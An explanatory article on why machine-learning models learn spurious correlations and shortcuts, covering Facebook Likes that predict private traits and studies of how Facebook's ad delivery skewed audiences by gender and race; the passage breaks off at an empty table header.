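# Unexpected associations in machine-learning systems: why models link unrelated features

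## How a model learns an association nobody chose

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It finds regularities in the examples and uses them to predict things such as what a photograph shows, what a customer will buy or which word comes next. A person would use many of the same regularities, but not all of them. For example, a developer might train an image classifier to tell cows from camels. People mostly photograph cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so the colour of the ground predicts the label almost as well as the animal does, and the classifier tends to label a cow on sand as a camel. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use this well-known case to show how far a model can depart from what its developer intended while still fitting the training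 data.

A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can use, such as a word, a patch of an image or a page someone liked. An *association* is a learned link by which the presence of one feature changes what the model outputs about something else. The phrase "promiscuous association" informally describes how readily models form such links between almost any two things. The established terms are *spurious correlation*, a link that holds in the training data but that people judge wrong to rely on, and *shortcut*, a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds two more names from the same literature: the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language, and "group-distributional non-robustness", meaning poor results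 on groups of examples where the usual link is missing. The names overlap, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature.

### Training as the reduction of average error

A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets them. In the standard method the developer supplies n examples, each an input x with the right answer y, and a loss function ℓ that scores how wrong a prediction is. Training then looks for the model f that makes the average loss as small as possible:

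(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Neural networks usually approach this minimum by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The formula contains only predictions and right answers, so it does not measure whether a link is causal or whether a person would find it sensible. If using the colour of the ground lowers the average loss, the parameters that respond to it grow, just as the parameters for horns or humps would. A model can also learn a weak link if it adds information that the other features lack, which is how a Facebook Like for curly fries could help to predict intelligence. The data do not determine which links a model will use. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed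 training set perfectly and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds, a problem that researchers call underspecification.

### Where the links come from

Some associations arise by chance. In a dataset with 1,000 examples and 100,000 features unrelated to the label, the correlation between any one feature and the label will rarely be exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. (For n examples of normally distributed data, the squared correlation follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) sets out.) A correlation of 0.14 is more than four standard errors from zero, and any single irrelevant feature has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching it.

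With 100,000 irrelevant features and 1,000 examples, at least one feature will probably have a correlation of about 0.14 with the label by chance. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the distribution of the largest chance correlation. When the features are uncorrelated with one another, the size of that correlation times √n behaves like the largest absolute value among p independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of examples and p is the number of features. For 100,000 draws, that value is typically about 4.4 or 4.5, and dividing by √1000 gives 0.14. About 5,000 of the irrelevant features would also pass the conventional test of statistical significance, which requires only a correlation about two standard errors from zero. Increasing the number of features to ten million would raise the largest correlation only to about 0.17, while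 reducing the number of examples to 100 would raise it above 0.4.

A model that combines features can achieve an even closer fit. In one dataset that Fan and colleagues examined, with 90 people and 47,292 measurements of gene activity, a standard method chose 25 measurements that together predicted the activity of another gene with a correlation of 0.92. They argue that this apparently strong fit should be compared with the best fit that any 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements could reach by luck, rather than with zero.

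Other links are real but not causal. A *confounder* is a third factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so bright nights go with large tides although neither causes the other. Similarly, if two clinics use different X-ray machines and treat people with different habits, an X-ray can carry information about those habits.

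Chance correlations shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples, n, grows, but more data does not remove the error caused by a confounder. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an ordinary regression's estimate of an effect was off by about 0.31 because a confounder was not properly accounted for, and the error was the same with 100 examples as with 1,600. The regression's 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

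How data is collected can also create a link that does not exist in the wider population. If a hospital admits only people who have at least one of two unrelated illnesses, every patient without the first illness must have the second, so having one appears to make the other less likely. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn this association, which is real in the records but does not hold for people in general.

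The last source is the model itself. A neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs instead of storing each association separately, so a training step that fits one example also changes the output for others, including some with no evident connection to it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses a text classifier that shows this in a simple form. A pretrained language model, which is kept fixed, turns each text into 768 numbers, and the classifier learns one weight for each number. Anything the classifier learns from reviews that mention a certain actor is stored in weights that also apply to every other review.

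In one experiment, researchers inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. The classifier then judged 76% of unaltered test reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 87% when the inserted name matched the review's sentiment and 57% when it did not. The names may also have carried associations from the language model's earlier training, and the experiment does not separate those from the link the researchers planted.

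### What held-out testing removes and what it leaves

Developers normally set some of their data aside before training and test the model on it afterwards. This deals well with luck. The feature that reached 0.14 in the training examples has no real relation to the label, so in 1,000 fresh examples its correlation is a new draw, centred on zero with the same standard error of 0.032. A model that leans on it gains nothing there and its score drops. (Some of the luck creeps back if the developer tries many models on the same held-out data and keeps the best.)

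Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal that a link is confounded, because those examples come from the same source as the training examples and the confounder affects both. The same is true of a link created by how the data were selected. To measure how much such tests can miss, Grunenwald and colleagues built shortcuts into three collections of text in three ways. In the first, the label determined which token they inserted into the text. In the second, a hidden coin flip influenced both the label and the text. In the third, they kept mostly examples in which a feature happened to agree with the label. They then tested the classifiers on held-out data with the same link and on data where it was reversed.

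| Origin of the shortcut | Amazon book reviews | AG News articles | IMDB film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label leaves a mark in the text | 81% → 12% | 81% → 42% | 81% → 15% |
| Confounder | 87% → 50% | 86% → 24% | 74% → 62% |
| Selection of examples | 84% → 54% | 93% → 76% | 79% → 21% |

*Accuracy on ordinary held-out data, then on data with the link reversed, from Grunenwald and colleagues. Guessing would give 25% on AG News and 50% on the others.*

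A reader could not guess the second figure in each pair from the first, although full reversal is a harsh test and these shortcuts were artificial. The researchers were studying a remedy called invariant risk minimisation, which changes the training objective to penalise links that do not work equally well in every group of training data. The groups must differ in how strong the shortcut is. Accuracy on the reversed data rose in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points, while ordinary held-out accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points because the shortcut still worked on that data.

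The same gap appears without planted tokens. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both programs use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving that order doesn't affect their performance, but it does change the statistics the model receives as input. The model explained 85% of the variation in the outcome on the original test problems (an R² of 0.85) but only 23% on the stretched ones, although the correct answers were the same. A model restricted to statistics that stretching cannot affect explained 45% on both.

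Tanaka and colleagues also define the idea formally. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer beyond what the core part supplies, but during deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. Held-out data cannot settle whether a model relies on it, because the definition refers to a deployment setting that those data do not represent. In Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT researchers warn that the model with the best average score can be the worst on data from a new setting.

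### Which of several predictive features a network uses

Often several features predict the label, and a network could use any of them. Which ones it uses depends partly on how well each predicts the label. In a second simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, an object's shape determined its label, while its colour agreed with the label only some of the time. As the agreement rose from 50% to 98%, the model relied increasingly on colour, and its accuracy on data with the colours reversed fell to 14%.

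A model also relies less on an unintended association when other features separate the classes easily. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from short biographies, in data where gender and profession went together in most cases, then tested them on data with that link reversed. They also gave a quarter of the training examples wrong labels, which further weakened the evidence from the text. For the five pairs of professions closest in meaning, accuracy fell to an average of 28%, and for attorney against paralegal it was 8%. For the five most distant pairs it averaged 58%, with rapper against paralegal at 77%.

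Even so, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that a network can favour a feature that is easier to learn over one that better predicts the label. The paper calls the first property availability and the second predictivity. Two results from 2026 partly explain why this happens.

The first is a proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). Its inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A network could label every example correctly by learning XOR, or all but the fraction λ by copying the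 third number.

The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fresh batch of examples at each step. All the weights start tiny. The third number correlates with the label on its own, so each step pushes its weights the same way and they grow exponentially. The weights that would compute XOR also grow exponentially, but the initial push on them is weaker by a factor of about √d. The network soon gets almost every example right, with high confidence, by copying the third number. Those examples then contribute little to the gradient, so the network has little left to push it toward learning XOR. The exceptions still produce errors, but there are too few of them to change the course of training. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that follow the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough examples for the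 network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem needs small initial weights, a sufficiently wide network, large batches and a small learning rate. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron, and the results are more favourable to learning XOR. In the calculation, the shortcut's weight levels off while the XOR weight keeps growing at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and about 0.09 with 1%, so XOR takes more than four times as long to catch up in the second case. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons learned XOR, but the network did not unlearn the shortcut, which other neurons kept.

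The second result is about learning speed more generally. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of examples, how far a training step on one would change the output for the other. The table splits into independent patterns, each with a number called its eigenvalue. With squared error and a very wide network, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λᵢ (unrelated to the λ above) shrinks over time t as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

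Lim and colleagues then ask which patterns those are when the data form clusters and most examples are in clusters that share the shortcut. For a linear network, the answer is explicit. For example, two clusters might be centred at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, one with 95% of the examples and the other with 5%, each with a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05 and 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the network learns the large cluster's direction seven times as fast. An imbalance remains after training, when the two directions have weights of 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, and 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. If the clusters had no spread, both weights would be 1.

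*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* derives a bias towards shortcuts in a network with a non-linear hidden layer but finds none in a linear network. Lim and colleagues do find a bias in a linear network. They attribute the difference to the earlier paper's assumption that the clusters have very little spread, which they think is unrealistic for real images.

They also use the kernel to build a measure of availability, the degree to which a proposed labelling of the examples lines up with the fast-learning patterns. They applied it to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on photographs of birds in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, and on photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour. In both, the shortcut labelling predicted the true label imperfectly but had the higher availability. The theory assumes a linear network and data in bell-shaped clusters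 at comparable distances from the origin. The result about speed also assumes infinite width. The ResNet-18 experiments test whether the theory holds outside these assumptions, but the test is weaker than it could be because the researchers identified each shortcut by looking through the trained network's predictions by hand, so the measure explained a preference they had already seen. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut.

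### Four grounds for calling a link spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test, because a fixed set of training data rarely shows what causes what. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found that researchers instead object to correlations on four grounds.

One ground for rejecting a correlation is relevance, which requires a model to use only what bears on its task. This depends on how someone has defined the task. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, and shows an angler holding one. The angler is irrelevant only because the task is to name the fish. A second ground is generalizability, which requires a correlation to hold in new data. Researchers rarely specify which new data, and no correlation would hold in all conceivable data.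 A third is human-likeness, which requires a model to use what a person would use. By this standard, recognising animals by the texture of their fur instead of their shape is a fault. But developers of medical systems often hope to outdo human judgement. A fourth is harmfulness, which rules out correlations that injure people or treat some groups worse than others.

A link can be acceptable by one standard and unacceptable by another. A system that detects abusive language may learn to associate mentions of minority groups with abuse. The correlation is real and stable, since these groups do attract a great deal of abuse, so it generalises. But it also leads the system to flag harmless posts in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024), Bell and Wang describe a program that screens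 job applications. The more closely it imitates human recruiters, the more of their prejudices it is likely to adopt, so it can be human-like and still harmful. The brightness of the night predicts the tides reliably and does no harm, so that link is spurious only in the statistician's sense.

Whether an association counts as a fault can also depend on where the model is used. Bell and Wang discuss a 2018 study of chest X-rays from three American hospitals, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed between hospitals, and so did the rate of pneumonia. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, but it would still help predict pneumonia in new images from the same three hospitals, so a developer who tested the network only there would not have seen it fail.

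## Facebook Likes that predict intelligence and other traits

Facebook users click "Like" to show approval of a page, which might be about a band, a brand, a food or a joke. In 2013 these Likes were public by default. A Like can indirectly indicate something about a person, as the metal token did about a hospital. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) measured how much a model could infer about people from their Likes alone.

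The researchers used data from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had installed myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. The volunteers shared their profiles, test scores and Likes, with an average of 170 Likes per person.

### From Likes to predictions

Kosinski and colleagues built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. Each cell held 1 if the volunteer had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.3% of the cells held a 1.

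They then compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a standard method that replaced the 55,814 columns with 100 new ones called components. Each component is a weighted mix of Likes, and the method chooses the weights so that the components together reproduce the original table as closely as possible. Pages that the same people tend to like therefore end up with similar weights. For a numerical trait such as age, a linear regression predicted the value from a person's scores on the components, C₁ to C₁₀₀:

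age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

For traits with two categories, the researchers used logistic regression, in which the same kind of sum gives the logarithm of the odds. They used only 30 components for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, because they had that information for fewer people. They tested each model by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting it on nine-tenths of the people, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

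The model has a coefficient, β, for each component rather than for each page, so the effect of a page about curly fries on predicted intelligence is the page's weight in each component times that component's β, summed over all components. The compression used the Likes of all 58,466 volunteers, but only 1,350 had taken the intelligence test, a set of visual puzzles called Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. The model could therefore link a page to intelligence through other pages its fans liked, even if few of those fans had taken the test.

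| Two-category trait | AUC | Numerical trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | Age | 0.75 |
| Male or female | 0.93 | Density of friendship network | 0.52 |
| Gay or straight (men) | 0.88 | Size of friendship network | 0.47 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | Openness | 0.43 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | Extraversion | 0.40 |
| Gay or straight (women) | 0.75 | Intelligence | 0.39 |
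| Parents separated before user was 21 | 0.60 | Satisfaction with life | 0.17 |

*Accuracy of predictions from Likes, from Kosinski and colleagues.*

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person from one group than to a random person from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's abstract describes the 0.88 for men as correct discrimination "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread as the share of men the model would label correctly. If the scores of gay and straight men followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off midway between them would flag about 80% of the gay men and about 20% of the straight men. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay according to their profiles, so only about 15% of the men flagged would be gay.

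The correlation of 0.39 for intelligence means the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in test scores. The result for openness looks more impressive, though only in comparison with a rather crude personality questionnaire that had 20 questions for five traits. The model's correlation was 0.43, while people who took the questionnaire twice had openness scores that correlated at 0.50. Later work found similar accuracy. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which correlations between personality and digital traces ranged from 0.29 to 0.40. Sinan Aral, who studied the spread of information at New York University, told Science News that the 2013 methods were sound but that the model did best on somewhat obvious traits, such as gender, age and race.

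### Curly fries and other odd predictors

Kosinski and colleagues listed some of the Likes that best predicted each trait. For high intelligence these included "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". For low intelligence they included the cosmetics chain Sephora, the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson and "I Love Being A Mom". Liking "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" was a strong sign that a man was straight. According to a University of Cambridge press release, non-smokers tended to like "That Spider is More Scared Than U Are". According to Reason (2013), they also liked Honda, while smokers liked the sportswear brand Under Armour.

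Kosinski and colleagues saw no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence. Their article does not report how strong this link was or how many test-takers had liked the curly fries page. Chance may have helped some pages onto a list drawn from so many, although cross-validation shows that the model as a whole did not depend on it.

Fewer than 5% of the users whose profiles identified them as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The model relied instead on popular pages that were each only moderately informative, including "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives", so users could reveal a good deal without liking any explicitly gay page.

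### How weak clues add up

Suppose that 10% of people have some trait, so the odds that a random person has it are 1 to 9. If 11% of people with the trait like a certain page and 10% of people without it do, then seeing that Like multiplies the odds by 11/10, or 1.1. The probability rises only from 10% to 10.9%. Thirty such Likes have a much larger effect, provided they are independent of one another both among people with the trait and among people without it:

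- combined multiplier: 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4
- new odds: 17.4 × 1/9 ≈ 1.94
- new probability: 1.94/(1 + 1.94) ≈ 66%

A real person usually has some Likes that raise the odds and others that lower them. If twenty Likes each multiplied the odds by 1.1 and ten each divided them by 1.1, the probability would reach only about 22%.

The calculation changes if the clues overlap. At the extreme, everyone who likes one of the thirty pages likes all of them, so the other twenty-nine add nothing and the probability stays at 10.9%. If the pages formed six independent groups of five duplicates, they would count as six clues and the probability would be about 16%. A model that assumed independence would give 66% in both cases, which is far too high. Regression reduces this double counting because it fits all the coefficients together, and the compression has already merged much of what overlapping Likes share.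 Dependence can also make clues more informative together than separately, as with the XOR function.

Kosinski and colleagues tested how accuracy grew with the number of Likes, using 500 people who had at least 300 each. Predictions from one random Like were better than guessing, and each further Like improved them less than the one before. Overlap in the information Likes carry would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on accuracy. In later work on personality, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Kosinski and Stillwell needed 10 Likes to judge a person's traits more accurately than coworkers did, and 70 to do better than close friends.

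### Why smart people might have liked curly fries

In *Your social media "likes" expose more than you think*, a talk for a general audience, University of Maryland computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck (2013) suggested how liking a page about curly fries could become linked to intelligence. Her explanation relies on homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves. An intelligent person might have created the page or liked it early on. That person's friends, who were probably intelligent too, would have seen the Like, and some would have liked the page themselves, exposing their own friends to it. After many such steps, the page's fans would be unusually intelligent because of where it started and how it spread, regardless of its subject.

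Golbeck called this a hypothesis, and no direct test of it seems to have been published. Such a test would need dated records of who liked the page, who their friends were and how they scored on the intelligence test. The evidence on parts of the account is mixed. Lewis, Gonzalez and Kaufman (2011), in *Social selection and peer influence in an online social network*, followed the Facebook activity of a cohort of college students for four years. Students who shared certain tastes in music and films were more likely to become friends, which fits Golbeck's claim that similar people befriend each other. But the researchers found little evidence that tastes spread between friends, except for classical music and jazz. This weakens the claim that Likes spread between friends but doesn't rule it out, because a Like for a snack takes one click and may spread more easily than a taste in films.

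An experiment by Michael Macy and colleagues gives better support to the idea that early fans matter. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (Ruch, Zhang and Macy, 2022) describes the experiment, in which liberals and conservatives rated various issues on ten separate websites. On eight of the sites, visitors could see earlier visitors' ratings. Whether an issue became a liberal or a conservative cause on those sites depended strongly on the politics of the first person to rate it, and the same issue became liberal on some sites and conservative on others. However, people don't take sides over scores on a puzzle test as they do over politics. In simulations reported in *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015), homophily and social influence turned very small links between lifestyle and ideology into large ones.

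A confounder could also produce an odd link without any spread. In 2017 Ruch and colleagues collected counts of the liberal and conservative Facebook users interested in each of 14,579 topics. They scored each topic's political alignment as 2 × (C/(C + L) − 0.5), where C is the number of conservatives and L the number of liberals, so scores ran from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative). Black musicians and performers were among the most liberal topics. When the researchers compared a topic's followers in each demographic group with that group's usual politics, alignment moved 27% towards the centre overall, and topics such as electric cars and Planned Parenthood replaced the performers among the most liberal. Age or education could similarly explain the link between curly fries and intelligence.

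In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found that their Likes and status updates explained 6% to 16% of the variation in income beyond what socio-demographic variables explained.

A link may also have a sensible cause that nobody has noticed. In *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, Mutz and Rao (2018) confirmed through a national survey that American liberals drink more lattes than conservatives. They traced the difference to liberals' greater openness to globalization, since people associate the drink with Europe (Neuroscience News, *Liberals Do Drink More Lattes, But Not For the Reasons You Think*). The lack of an obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence is therefore weak evidence that the page's content was irrelevant.

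If Golbeck is right, publicity could destroy the link. Her talk has had more than two million views, and people who liked the page after watching it may not resemble its first fans. Suppose a page had 1,000 fans who scored 8 IQ points above average, and 9,000 people of average intelligence then joined them. The difference would fall to 0.8 points, but a model fitted to the old data would still treat the newcomers like the original fans. A Researchscape blog post suggests that liking curly fries now probably means having seen the talk, but it gives no measurements. Slides by Stillwell (2018) list "Thunderstorms" and "Science" among the signs of high IQ, but not "Curly Fries". The slides give only a short selection, so the omission does not show that the link had weakened.

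### How accurate platforms' own inferences are

Advertising platforms also infer traits from behaviour. According to *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), Google classified some users as homeowners because their activities resembled those of people who had told the company they owned a home. Predicting intelligence from Likes works in the same general way. But Google inferred most of its interest labels more directly, from the subjects of a user's searches, videos and other activities.

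*Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's profiles of 158 people with what those people reported about themselves. When Google assigned a gender, it was right for 95% of people, and when it assigned an age range, it was right for 89%. It misclassified all four non-binary participants.

Facebook's lists of users' interests, which advertisers could use to target ads, were less reliable. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, a Pew Research Center report, Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019) asked 963 American users to look at their lists. 59% called their list very or somewhat accurate, and 27% called it not very or not at all accurate. Facebook had also given about half of the users a political label. Of those, 73% said the label was at least somewhat accurate, but 36% of the self-described moderates among them said it was not.

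People who judge a list of interests as a whole can miss many wrong entries. NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* describes how Sabir, Lafontaine and Das (2022) checked individual entries. They created 14 Facebook accounts, controlled everything the accounts did and recorded which interests appeared. About 33% of the interests were inaccurate or irrelevant. Just scrolling through a page could add an interest, and Facebook's system did not seem to take context into account, so a post complaining about green cheese might lead to advertisements for it. When the researchers asked 146 real users about their own lists, the users rejected 29% of the entries. These mistakes come from treating any contact with a subject as a liking for it, a simpler failure than a hidden correlation between a snack and a test score.

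In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019) asked 220 people in the United States and Pakistan to rate a random selection of the interests that Google, Facebook and the data broker eXelate had recorded for them. Facebook alone listed an average of 524 interests per person. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the entries they rated. Because people may not always know what will interest them until they see it, the researchers also asked about the advertisements. Participants seldom found the ones linked to low-rated interests useful.

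## How Facebook's ad system chose audiences from images people could not see

Advertisers on Facebook can specify who may see an ad, using inferred interests and details such as location. This eligible audience is usually far larger than the budget can reach, so the platform chooses which of its members will see the ad. This choice, known as *ad delivery*, can depend on associations the advertiser doesn't know about.

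### The auction behind each ad

Whenever a user's screen has space for an ad, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the ads for which that user is eligible. Advertisers don't usually bid for individual users. They set a budget and a goal, such as getting people to click on a link, and Facebook bids on their behalf. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook ranks the ads by "total value". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

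total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance, as estimated by the platform's machine-learning models, that this user will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score depends on the ad's content, such as its text and image.

Suppose two ads have the same quality score, so only the bid and the estimated chance of a click matter. One ad bids $2 for a click and has an estimated 1% chance of getting it from this user, for a product of 0.02. The other bids $1 and has an estimated 3% chance, for a product of 0.03, so it wins with half the bid.

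The auction can also turn a small difference in the estimates into a large difference in the audience. If an ad bids $1 per click and the estimated chance of a click is 2.2% for a typical man and 1.8% for a typical woman, the bid multiplied by that chance is 2.2 cents for the man and 1.8 cents for the woman. Against a rival ad worth 2 cents for everyone, the ad would win every auction for these men and lose every auction for these women. In practice, estimates and rival ads vary from person to person, so the effect is smaller.

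### Budget, words and pictures

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether Facebook's ad delivery alone could skew an ad's audience by gender or race. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. The ads in each comparison ran at the same time and targeted the same audience, often all American adults or a large random sample of them.

Ali and colleagues began by varying only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. The likely reason is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had suggested this after their own ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although the women who saw them clicked more often.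 This effect can occur without any association between an ad's content and gender, so Ali and colleagues kept the budget fixed in their other experiments.

They then compared an ad for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics. With a blank image, no text and only a link to a relevant website, the bodybuilding ad reached 48% men and the cosmetics ad 40%. Adding text or a headline changed little. When the researchers added a picture, the bodybuilding ad reached 91% men and the cosmetics ad 5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the bodybuilding ad's average as over 75%.)

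Swapping the two pictures reduced the skew but did not remove it. The ad with the cosmetics text and the bodybuilding picture came closest to an even split between men and women, while the ad with the bodybuilding text and the cosmetics picture still went mainly to women. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on ads that had been running for six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so users' responses could not easily explain the reversal. The skew was also present from the start of each run, before many people could have responded.

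### Photographs that looked like blank squares

These results suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself, but it might still have been reacting very quickly to the first few viewers' responses. To find out which was happening, Ali and colleagues needed pictures that a computer could tell apart but a person could not.

An image file can include an "alpha channel", which records how transparent each pixel is. The researchers took five photographs of stereotypical interest to men and five of stereotypical interest to women, and made a copy of each that was over 98% transparent. Facebook displayed the copies on a white background, so people saw a white square. The researchers confirmed this by sending the ads to their own accounts. The files still contained all the image data. (Complete transparency would not have worked, because Facebook's upload check treated such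 images as duplicates and refused them.)

The researchers ran 25 ads with the same headline, text and link. Ten used visible photographs, ten used transparent copies of those photographs, and five used truly blank images. When the audience was drawn from random phone numbers, men made up about 43% of the people reached by ads with "masculine" images and 39% of those reached by ads with "feminine" images. When all American adults were eligible, the figures were about 58% and 44%. The figures for the blank images fell in between. Within each set, the transparent copies reached statistically the same mix of men and women as the visible photographs.

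People who received a transparent ad saw the same white square whichever photograph was in the file. The headline and link were also identical, so any difference in how men and women responded to them would have been the same for every ad. Only software that read the file could distinguish the "masculine" ads from the "feminine" ones, so an automated classification must have caused the difference in delivery.

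The experiment rules out reactions to these particular ads as the cause, but not reactions to earlier ones. Platforms use records of how people responded to past ads to predict who will respond to new ones, and the link between certain pictures and men probably came from such records. If so, the link still affected delivery when the photographs were invisible to people and could not attract anyone.

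Ali and colleagues do not know how the classifier worked. It may have processed the full picture without applying the transparency setting, or detected faint traces in the almost white version. The gap was also much smaller than the one between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, even for the visible photographs. One possible reason is that the researchers set these ads to reach many people, whereas they set most of their other ads to get clicks.

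### Ads for jobs and homes

Facebook told advertisers the gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers estimated race using North Carolina's public voter records, which include it. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's probable race from the region where the ad was delivered. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, so the researchers could not classify them.

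The researchers first advertised lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 45% white for a general list, 80% white for a country music list and 13% white for a hip-hop list. They then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. The audience for lumberjack ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because all the job ads had the same budget and targeted the same people at the same time.

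The results for housing were harder to interpret. Ads for luxury rentals reached an audience that was 27% white, about the same as an ad that just linked to Google, while ads for cheap houses to buy reached an audience that was 49% white. Ali and colleagues could not say which properties of the ads caused the difference.

The job ads also differed in picture, text, headline and link, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the skew in delivery. Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe only their own ads, and that other ads for lumberjack jobs might reach a different audience. They see little legal significance in skewed delivery of cosmetics ads, but they consider it potentially discriminatory for job and housing ads.

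### Whose face is in the picture

Employers often choose a photograph of a person to suggest whom they hope to recruit. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, studied how the person pictured affects who sees an ad. They bought 100 stock photographs, five for each combination of two races, two genders and five age groups, and used each in an otherwise identical ad for a career guide. Their target audience had equal numbers of Black and white voters, and of men and women, in every age group. They inferred race as Ali and colleagues had, but used two distant states, Florida and North Carolina, which left less than 1% of deliveries unclassifiable.

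Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, any of which might affect delivery. The researchers therefore repeated the test with faces from StyleGAN 2, a neural network that generates realistic portraits. They generated 50,000 faces and had another program label each one's apparent age, gender and race. They used these labels to work out how to adjust the network's internal values to change one trait while leaving the rest of the portrait much the same. However, making a face look female also tended to broaden its smile.

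| Change in the face | Share of audience measured | Stock photos, all ages | Stock photos, younger users | Generated faces, younger users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
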